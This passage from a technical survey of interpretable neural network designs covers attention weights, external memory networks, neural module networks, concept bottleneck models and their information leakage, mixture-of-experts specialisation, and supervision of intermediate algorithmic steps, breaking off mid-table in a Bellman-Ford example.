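Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the problem because its vector for a word also contains information about the surrounding words. A high weight on "garden" may then reflect information the LSTM carried there from elsewhere in the story. This explanation is convincing, but the networks with separate word vectors were also much less accurate at answering questions, and even the LSTM versions scored only 48% and 62% on the second and third bAbI tasks.

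In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights. One network had put most of its weight on the word "waste" in a negative film review. They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the network's score for the review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, bypassing the trained part of the network that computes them. The network reduces each film review in this dataset, which averages 179 words, to one number. Many sets of weights can produce the same number, so finding a second set doesn't mean that the network didn't use the first.

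They also checked whether the networks needed their attention weights by training versions that had to weight every word equally. On a news dataset, the score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights can't do much harm to a network that does almost as well without them, so the news results aren't evidence either way. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights helped somewhat there.

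Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the attention weights from a trained LSTM to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. They then trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words, and its weights gave only 0.503. The original weights must therefore contain information about which words matter. On records of anaemia patients, however, the imitator's weights worked as well as the original's.

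The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Jain and Wallace object to treating attention weights as the only explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defend them as one possible explanation among several. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained text classifiers and reached an intermediate conclusion. The weights were a noisy predictor of how much each input mattered to the model's output, and gradient-based rankings sometimes predicted this better.

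Most of this evidence comes from text classification, and a memory that answers questions is a more favourable case. The network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues builds each slot only from the words of one sentence and that sentence's position, so the slot contains nothing else from the story. The task also seems to matter. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, cites a later study in which weights agreed with other measures and with human judgement when the input had two parts, such as a passage and a question, but not when it was a single text. A large weight on "John took the milk there" is therefore good evidence that the network used that sentence, but it doesn't show what information the network took from it.

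### Memories that the network writes itself

So far, the designer has filled the memory, with one sentence per slot. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, let the network do the writing. A controller, which can be an LSTM or an ordinary network without recurrence, produces the weights for each read and write. To write, it also produces an erase vector $e$ and an add vector $a$, and each slot $i$ changes according to its weight $w(i)$:

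$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\,e_t] + w_t(i)\,a_t.$$

Suppose one slot records that Mary is in the kitchen, and she then moves to the garden. If the weight is 0.9 and every entry of $e$ is 1, the slot keeps 10% of "kitchen" and gains 90% of "garden". A slot with zero weight does not change.

The controller can find a slot by its content, as a memory network does, or by its position. To move by position, it shifts the weights from its previous step along by one slot. A shift that isn't perfectly sharp spreads the weight a little, for example to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 over three neighbouring slots, and after many steps the controller would lose the location. It can therefore raise the weights to a power and rescale them. Squaring these three raises the middle one to 0.97.

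When Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, they could see the whole algorithm in its read and write weights. The network wrote each vector to the next slot in turn, then returned to the first slot and read the vectors back in the same order. The researchers wrote this procedure as a program of about a dozen lines. The network still copied well at more than twice the training length, whereas an LSTM without the memory broke down soon after length 20. In a sequence of 120, the network with memory repeated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back by one place.

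The weights also helped to diagnose an error in a task where the network had to predict each bit from the previous five. The network kept a running tally for each five-bit pattern in a separate slot. One of its mistakes occurred when the pattern was 01101 but the controller accessed the slot for 01111.

In a third task, the network saw a list of items, each three vectors long, then one of those items again, and had to produce the item that followed it in the list. The read weights jumped straight to the right location but did not show how the controller had found it. Graves and colleagues then noticed that the controller also wrote a vector to memory at the marker after each item, and that the key it later searched with matched that vector. They concluded that the vector was a compressed code for the item just finished. When the item appeared again as the question, the controller recomputed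 the code, found the slot where it was stored, and moved one slot further. They identified the code from when the network wrote it and what it later matched, though they still couldn't read it.

An LSTM controller has its own memory, and information kept there never appears in the external memory. Graves and colleagues note that a controller without recurrence is often easier to interpret because it has to store everything it needs to remember in the external memory. However, it can combine only as many stored vectors at a time as it has read heads (the parts that each produce one set of read weights). For sorting, it did best with eight read heads.

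### Visible addresses, hidden contents

The Neural Turing Machine could overwrite data that was still needed, could not free used slots, and lost the order of its writes whenever it jumped to another part of memory. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which keeps a usage score for every slot and a table of links $L$. The entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot $i$ directly after slot $j$. If it writes to slots 3, 7 and 1 in that order, then $L[7,3]$ and $L[1,7]$ are close to 1. When a head is reading slot 3, multiplying its weights by $L$ moves it to slot 7, and multiplying by the transpose of $L$ then moves it back.

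In one experiment, a DNC was trained on random networks of nodes and tested on part of the London Underground. It read a list of 84 connections, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line", then a starting station and a series of lines to take, and had to name the stations along the way. It got 98.8% of seven-step journeys right, but only 55.3% when it had to find a shortest route of four steps. The best LSTM tested never got past the first and easiest stage of the training.

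Much of the DNC's method is visible in its read and write weights. While reading the map, it wrote each connection to a separate slot. When it answered, one read head followed the links forward through the list of instructions, while a second searched by content for the next connection. In the blog post *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) mention that one can see which locations the network read for each answer.

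Graves and colleagues trained a decoder to identify what a memory slot contains, such as the connection from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, because the weights alone don't show this. They trained it on 40,000 stored vectors, using the connection the network had just received as the correct answer for each. The decoder let them follow the last step of a journey. The search key decoded to a connection with no destination, and the matching slot contained the same connection with the destination filled in.

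The researchers knew what each slot should contain for the map, but in a puzzle with numbered blocks they tried to decode the network's first move, which nobody had given it. The DNC received several goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and only later received an instruction to carry out one of them. The researchers noted which slots it read at that point, then looked at what those slots had contained just after the network wrote the goal. From these vectors, a simple classifier predicted the first move correctly 89% of the time, compared with 17% from guessing based on how common each move was. Up to about 60 steps could pass between the writing and the move.

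So the network seems to have stored a plan before its input showed whether the plan would be needed. The visible addresses helped greatly by showing the researchers which few slots to decode. The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban agent, where Bush and colleagues edited the decoded plan and the agent then took the other route. Graves and colleagues report no such edit, so the stored move could be a by-product that the controller never used.

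The DNC also did well on bAbI. Trained on all 20 tasks at once, the best of 20 networks had an average error of 3.8%, about half that of the best earlier network trained the same way. But the DNC read the stories one word at a time and learned what to write to memory, so a high weight on slot 212 doesn't point to any particular sentence. This would also make the DNC hard to supervise with supporting-fact labels. A new entry can go in any free slot, so there is no correct slot to label, and the labels would have to apply to the contents instead.

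### Learned vectors or written facts

Recent language models with added memory follow two approaches, one of which does not use slots. *Titans* (2025) stores the past in the weights of a small network inside the main one. When new input arrives, the model measures how badly this small network predicts it and adjusts the weights using the gradient of that error, which the paper calls surprise. This is the same kind of step as in ordinary training, but it continues while the model is in use. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, describes the additional factors that control how quickly the memory fades. It also criticizes the original for providing no code and leaving several design choices unclear.

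Such a memory has no addresses to print. Each stored fact is spread over many weights, and later facts change the same weights. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a small version of Titans on 10, 25 and 50 facts. The model learned all of them during storage, but it could complete a fact on demand only 0 to 40% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 45 to 85%. A table that stores each fact separately under an exact key scored 100% on every test, as expected of a lookup table. The test was tiny and meant to promote the table, so it's a poor guide to how well large versions of Titans work. It does show that this kind of memory can hold a fact that the model can't retrieve, which is also a problem for anyone checking what the model has stored.

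*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) attaches separately trained memory modules to a language model whose weights stay fixed, and measures how much each module contributes to answering factual questions. This measurement can identify which module an answer depends on, but not which fact within it, because each module holds many facts.

A vector memory is much easier to manage if each vector comes from a known piece of text. In 2015, *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* loaded a memory network with facts from Freebase, a large public database, and then added facts from another source without retraining the network. KBLaM, a system from 2024, does something similar for a modern language model by turning each entry of a knowledge base into a pair of vectors. *KARLA* (2026) notes that KBLaM's entries can be updated without retraining, but that the model has to attend to the entire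 knowledge base for every question. Nobody can read the vectors themselves, but people can read the original entries instead.

The other approach leaves the facts as text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models from the start to look facts up in a database. For the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London", the model learns to write a request for Lovelace's birthplace, and the database inserts "London". Training does not score the model on predicting "London", so it puts little pressure on the model to memorise that fact. On standard benchmarks, these models did about as well as much larger ones.

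The table sets out what a person can do with each kind of memory.

| Memory | See which entry the network read | Read the entry | Correct one fact | Supervise the lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence per slot, as in Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the original sentence | Replace the sentence | Label the relevant sentences |
| Slots written by the network, as in the DNC | Yes | Only with a trained decoder | No demonstrated method | No single correct slot |
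| Memory in weights, as in *Titans* | No | No | No direct method | Only through the output |
| Database entries as vectors, as in KBLaM | Yes | Yes, from the original entry | Convert the new entry | Label the relevant entry |
| Text database, as in Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rewrite the entry | Label the request |

Correcting an entry only helps if the model relies on it. A common method is to retrieve relevant documents and put them in the prompt, but *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out that this leaves the model's own knowledge largely intact. When a document and the model's weights disagree, the model may follow either. Leaving the looked-up values out of the training loss is meant to prevent this conflict, but the model still stores some knowledge in its weights, and the same fact may appear in a sentence where nobody marked it for lookup.

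Labels are also easier to get here than they were for Weston and colleagues. KARLA answers from a database the user already has and generates its training examples from that database, so no one has to mark the relevant facts by hand.

Storing memory as text can expose the intermediate fact that stayed hidden in every vector memory in this section. With a database of written facts about Mary's story, a model could first look up who holds the ball and get "Mary", then look up Mary's location and get "garden". Both queries and both results would be recorded. However, the database stores each fact as a thing, a relation and a value, and much of what people write doesn't fit that form. *Co-LMLM* drops the fixed form and stores pieces of text in a general index, which the model searches with a vector. A person can still read the retrieved text, but can no longer read the query because it is a vector.

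## Reading and supervising networks built from modules

A look-up in a text database is easy to follow because the query and the result are both words. Neural module networks aim to make every step of a computation similarly easy to follow. A separate small network handles each step and passes on a result simple enough for a person to inspect.

### From a question to a chain of modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images. Most modules produce an attention map, which gives each region of the image a number. In the terms of later papers, "find" marks the regions that match a word, "relocate" moves the marks (upwards for "above", for example), and "and" combines two maps. A final module, such as "exist" or "count", turns a map into an answer. The layout determines which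 modules run and how they connect.

Suppose an image shows a red square, a blue circle directly below it, and a red triangle in a bottom corner. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout is exist(and(find[red], relocate[above](find[circle]))). With invented numbers, the maps might look like this:

| Module | Red square | Blue circle | Red triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
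| find[red] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| find[circle] | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| relocate[above] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| and | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Relocate" takes the map of the circle and marks the region above it. "And" keeps the smaller of the two numbers in each region, which leaves only the red square, and "exist" outputs "yes". If "relocate" had moved the marks down instead of up, the third row would show the mistake.

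A module's name does not guarantee what it computes. The module for finding cats starts with random weights and is never trained on labels showing where the cats are. Andreas and colleagues relied on reuse to give each module its function. Every question about cats uses the same module, in many different layouts, and finding cats is the behaviour that works in all of them. In their first version, even the "and" module had to learn how to combine two maps, while later designs fixed it as the minimum of the two.

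This worked well on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple images of coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an LSTM-based network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers left the longest questions out of the training set, the module network still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly.

Photographs were harder for the module network, which alone answered 42.7% of a large set of human-written questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for an LSTM that received no image. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the module network's prediction with that of an LSTM that read the question, which raised accuracy to 54.8%. Because the LSTM can predict that a bear is brown without the image, the answer may not depend on the attention map. This leakage around the modules was part of the original design.

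### Where the layout comes from

Andreas and colleagues got their layouts from a standard grammar parser and a few rules. They checked 50 results by hand and found that the parser handled most questions about simple properties but often got harder ones wrong. For example, it reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to whether the people are "likely".

The parser failed altogether on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of blocks, balls and cylinders with long questions about them. A program generated each question, so the correct layout is known. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) used these programs to train an LSTM to convert a question into a layout. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar system, N2NMN.

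Gradient descent can't train a discrete choice of module, so both groups used reinforcement learning, which tries out layouts and makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning alone is difficult because a correct layout earns no reward until its modules work, and the modules can't learn their functions from incorrect layouts. Training the network to imitate labelled layouts first avoids this problem.

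*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduces Stack-NMN, which runs every module at every step and averages the results using learned weights. Like the memory networks that use a softmax, it avoids a hard choice, in this case between modules. After training without labelled layouts, it put more than 98% of the weight on a single module at a typical step, so a person can still read off a layout.

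| Network | Labelled layouts used in training | Accuracy on CLEVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N2NMN | None | 69.0% |
| N2NMN | All, about 700,000 | 83.7% |
| LSTM that writes programs | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| LSTM that writes programs | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| LSTM that writes programs | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Stack-NMN | None | 93.0% |
| Stack-NMN | All, about 700,000 | 96.5% |

CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4% of them, yet they provide nearly all of the benefit. With soft choices, training without labels lowers the score by only 3.5 percentage points. N2NMN's lower scores may be partly due to its older image-processing network.

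The table also suggests that making the interface between modules readable lowers accuracy only slightly. Johnson and colleagues' modules pass on 128 numbers for each of 196 image regions, or 25,088 in all, and nobody can read these directly. Stack-NMN's modules pass on one number per region, and with full labels the network scores almost as well. But modules aren't necessary for high accuracy. MAC, a network that repeats one general-purpose step, got 98.9% without any labelled layouts.

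A written layout can show why a network fails. Johnson and colleagues trained their system on questions with short programs and tested it on questions with longer ones. It got 55.3% right, compared with 64.3% for an ordinary network, and the layouts showed that it did poorly because the LSTM was writing programs that were too short. A fixed set of modules also limits what a layout can express. For example, this system lacks a module needed to answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?"

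In some newer systems, a large language model writes the layout, so nobody has to label layouts for training. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes one such system, VisProg, whose programs call ready-made vision models. One of these models locates objects, and its output is easy to check. Another answers whole questions about the image, and a program that relies on it is as hard to inspect as an undivided network.

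Readable steps do not always help people understand what a network will do. Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how clear the steps of Stack-NMN and MAC were, on a scale from 1 to 4. They also hid the final answers and asked people to predict whether the network had got each question right, a task where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure |
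| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack-NMN, with labelled layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

People found the first network the clearest, but their predictions about it were no better than guessing, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to produce the expected layout without solving the problem that way. The study shows that an impression of clarity is a poor test of an explanation, but it doesn't establish that labelled layouts make a network harder to predict, because the margins of error overlap.

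### Right layout, wrong jobs

Even with a correct layout, a module may not do the job its name suggests. In N2NMN, Hu and colleagues noticed that a "find" module meant to locate a red metallic thing also used the word "right" from the question. Because the next module would look to the right of whatever the first one found, the first could sensibly search mainly in the left half of the image, although "find the red metallic thing" doesn't include that restriction.

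*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* measured how common such behaviour is. One set of tests used pairs of photographs, each with a statement such as "All the dogs are black". For this statement, the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers. In one example, the network correctly answered "false", but "find" had missed a dog because it was already partly selecting for black things, which is another module's job.

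The researchers gave the network correct layouts and annotated 536 examples with the boxes that each module should select. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct boxes that the module selects. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the two and is 1 when both are perfect. If "find" should select three dogs but selects two of them and a cushion, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The best possible average F1 was 0.89, because the network could only choose among boxes that another program had proposed.

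| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undivided network | 71.7% | none |
| Modules, flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, "count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, "count" also handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with supervised "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with supervision and restricted word vectors | 68.7% | 0.47 |

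The network with the flexible "count" was nearly as accurate as the undivided network, but its modules' outputs were mostly wrong. This "count" module received the image features, so it could find the dogs by itself and depended little on a correct map from "find". In one case "find" produced meaningless probabilities and "count" still returned the right number. The replacement in the fourth row receives only the map and the overlap between boxes, and has fewer than 300 adjustable weights. It can't return the right number unless the earlier modules work correctly.

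Supervision gave a further improvement. The researchers first trained "find" and "filter" on another dataset in which the objects already had labelled boxes, so they didn't need to label the main task. The network's vector for "llamas" also contained information from the rest of the sentence. When the sentence mentioned eating, "find" selected no llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The last change, removing the other words before computing the vector, corrected this.

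Together, these changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That is a good trade, but 0.47 is still far below 0.89, and it is an average of widely varying scores. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, so someone who checked only common objects would trust the maps too much.

The second set of tests used questions about written passages. Here, each module spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the passage, and the error for a module is

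$$I = -\sum_i \log \sum_{j \in S_i} p_j,$$

where $S_i$ is the $i$-th stretch of text that the module should select and $p_j$ the weight on word $j$. If there are two such stretches and each gets a weight of 0.4, the error is 1.8. If each gets 0.001, it is 13.8. Supervising some of the modules reduced the average error from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing the quality of the answers. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised it to 8.4, because "find" then had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself instead of listing them all.

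Removing the module that predicts answers directly from the passage also reduced the error, from 9.5 to 6.9 in a version trained without labelled layouts, but the answer score dropped from 63.5 to 60.8. This module can answer questions that the others can't express, so a designer has to choose between covering those questions and making sure the other modules perform their intended functions.

Faithful modules may also generalize better to new kinds of question, but the evidence is mixed. When one text network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising its modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the photographs, however, the least faithful network tended to do best on new layouts. Faithfulness is therefore worth pursuing if someone will read the maps, but it only sometimes improves the answers.

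### Concept bottlenecks

The simplest supervised interface has two modules. The first predicts a list of human concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from that list alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Any network can become a concept bottleneck model if one layer has exactly one unit per concept and training pushes each unit towards its concept's correct value.

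Let $g$ be the first module and $f$ the second. Koh and colleagues trained them in three ways:

- Independent training teaches $g$ to predict the concepts and $f$ to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches $g$ first, then trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g(x), c_j)$, where $L_Y$ is the error in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

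On the x-rays, all three bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network or better, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%, the joint version 19.9% and the other two about 24%. Training on the concepts also made them much easier to read from the network. Linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong.

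A user can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that number and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the x-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation leaves out the mistakes that real users would make.

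Correction worked best with independent training, because that version of $f$ had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error on the x-rays, because the second module had learned to use something in those ten numbers other than the concepts they were meant to represent.

### How information leaks through a concept

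In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a model on a task where its concepts should be useless. The model had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but every 4 and 5 had been removed from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", and a model predicting from them should have done no better than guessing, yet this one was right 69% of the time.

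The information is in the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first module gives a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the two look alike, and gives a 6 a 0.1% chance. Both predictions correctly mean "no", but the second module can learn that 3% suggests an odd digit and 0.1% an even one. This can happen even when the concepts are perfectly accurate, so concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first module before the second, so the first module had never received any information about odd and even numbers.

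Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when both are positive or neither is. Otherwise, it depends on the third. The test's score was the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The best possible score with the true concepts is 0.875, because a quarter of such pairs tie, which lowers the score by 1/8. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must also have used information about the third quantity. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

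*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters in medicine. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy may have concepts such as tumour grade but none for whether the cancer has spread. If it encodes signs of spread in the number for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for the wrong reason.

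The obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 50% on data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Parisini and colleagues consider models with rounded concepts and independent training free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the input. The bird model has room for this, since it has 112 yes-or-no values and eight are enough to identify one of 200 species.

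### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. Suppose an answer is "yes" if concept 1 or concept 2 is true, and each is true half the time, independently. The answer is "yes" in three cases out of four, so it contains 0.81 bits of information. If concept 1 is true, the answer is certain, and if it is false, one bit of uncertainty remains, for an average of 0.5 bits. Knowing the true value of concept 1 therefore provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the answer. Anything beyond that in the model's number for concept 1 is leakage.

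When they trained models on this task with weak concept supervision ($\lambda = 0.01$), the values for concept 1 were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. A second score measures what each concept reveals about the *other* concepts. Across models and datasets, the scores predicted well how a model would respond to corrections. Parisini and colleagues name four main causes of leakage: too few concepts, too little supervision of them, concept representations with too much capacity, and a second module that doesn't suit the task.

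Concept embedding models, a popular variant, pass on a whole vector for each concept. The main objection to them is that these vectors have room for information beyond the concept itself. The models are often as accurate as undivided networks, but Parisini and colleagues found that this was mainly because of the extra information in the vectors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that they can be less interpretable than the plain design.

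*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure of leakage, which is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts. For the odd and even digits, that is 69% − 50%, or 19 points. This measure can miss leakage in a model that is inaccurate for other reasons, and the best achievable accuracy is usually unknown outside artificial tasks.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this problem by retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the answer. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten image classes. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage. The test requires a second training run, which takes little compute for a small image classifier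 but a lot for a large language model.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, the concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Anyone measuring leakage should therefore also check that correcting a concept changes the answer. *Chat-CBM* (2025) did this and found that a standard bottleneck on one dataset was accurate but barely responded to corrections. It replaced the second module with an unmodified language model that receives the concepts, and corrections then worked.

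None of this makes up for missing concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to use only its listed concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. If the list is incomplete, the designer can extend it, accept lower accuracy, or allow some leakage and measure it.

### Language models with a concept layer

Listing every relevant concept is hard for text, since almost any concept may matter for the next word. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) added concept layers to language models for classifying and generating text. An earlier method used GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, which limited it to about 250 samples per dataset. The new method handled more than 500,000 samples without querying GPT-4 for labels.

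*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. According to the company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a concept module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Users can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model runs. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppresses them to change the response.

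Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model learned without labels, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. People named these afterwards, so they are closer to the features researchers find in ordinary models than to Koh and colleagues' labeled concepts, such as bone spurs.

Part of a prediction can also bypass the bottleneck's named concepts. The documentation for Guide Labs' software package lists a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity" alongside the concepts, and even a small term can matter, as the probabilities of 3% and 0.1% showed. A change in the output after suppressing a concept also doesn't show that the concept contains only what its name suggests. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability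 both improved as the models grew, contrary to the usual assumption that one must be traded for the other. If that result holds up under leakage tests, it will be the most important in this area, because lower accuracy has been the main reason not to use such designs.

### Do learned routes produce nameable parts?

So far, a person has decided what each part should do. It would take less effort to provide some unnamed modules and a router that sends each input to one or more of them, and let training determine what each module does.

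*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this on artificial tasks with a known correct division. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, such as sums of two numbers with different fixed weights, and each example included a marker for the rule that applied. The networks had as many modules as there were rules. The researchers trained about 20,000 models, including some in which they assigned one module to each rule by hand.

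They measured how far the modules collapsed, meaning that some went unused, and how well they specialised. One of their specialisation scores is

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between the module used and the rule, and $R$ is the number of rules. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 does nothing. Knowing the module then provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so $S = 0.25$. A perfect division scores 0.

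The hand-assigned networks usually performed best, particularly with many rules. Networks that learned their own routing were only slightly better than undivided networks. They collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems got worse as the number of rules increased. Giving the router nothing but the rule marker helped only slightly. A good division existed and would have improved performance, but training didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that learned routing needs further constraints, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly.

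Results are more encouraging for mixture-of-experts language models, which also learn their routing. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in experts with neurons in ordinary layers, using probes limited to a few neurons at a time. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts per token. Herbst and colleagues then automatically described hundreds of experts and found that most handled narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

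The two findings are compatible because Mittal and colleagues asked whether modules match a division known in advance, while Herbst and colleagues looked for any description that fits. An expert can have a clear function that no designer would have thought to specify. Training methods also affect specialisation. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), one of 256 experts in a layer specialised in words such as "hurricane", "storm" and "cyclone". The paper compared two kinds of router and found that the training recipe, not the router, produced this specialisation.

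It is less clear whether experts are useful units for locating *facts*. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. One study suggests that mixture-of-experts models spread their knowledge even more widely than ordinary models do, and another suggests that their abilities depend on many experts working together across layers. But in a third study, switching off individual experts reliably changed a model's behaviour.

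Even an expert with a clear function exposes less of its computation than a module does in the networks of Andreas and colleagues. The "Find" module passes on a map that a person can print, while an expert adds its result to the same unlabelled hidden state that every other part of the model uses. An engineer may be able to tell from the router's choice that the model was closing a bracket, but would still need a probe to find out which bracket.

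## Training a network on its intermediate steps

Training can push a network to store an intermediate result in a known place if someone knows what the result should be. Labels for supporting sentences, layouts and concepts supervise one part of a computation. For a classical algorithm, labels can cover every step because a program can print the correct value of each variable as it runs.

### The step loss on a small graph

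Let $h_t$ be the hidden state after step $t$ and $s_t$ the correct intermediate value. A decoder $g$, often a single linear layer, predicts $s_t$ from $h_t$. The total loss over $T$ steps is

$$L = L_{\text{ans}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(g(h_t),\, s_t\big),$$

where $L_{\text{ans}}$ is the error in the final answer, $\ell$ the error in a decoded step, and $\lambda$ sets how much the steps count. For a number, $\ell$ is usually the squared error. For a choice between options, it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. Unlike the training of a probe, the step loss also adjusts the weights that produced $h_t$. It constrains only the part of $h_t$ that the decoder reads, so the rest can still carry other information to later steps.

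The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a starting node, makes a good example. Each node $i$ stores its best known distance from the start, $x_i$. In every round, it checks whether a route through a neighbour $j$ would be shorter:

$$x_i \leftarrow \min\Big(x_i,\; \min_j\,(x_j + e_{ji})\Big),$$

where $e_{ji}$ is the length of the edge between them. Take four nodes with edges A–B (0.9), A–C (0.2), C–B (0.3) and B–D (0.4), starting from A. The table gives each node's distance and the previous node on its route.

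| Round | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
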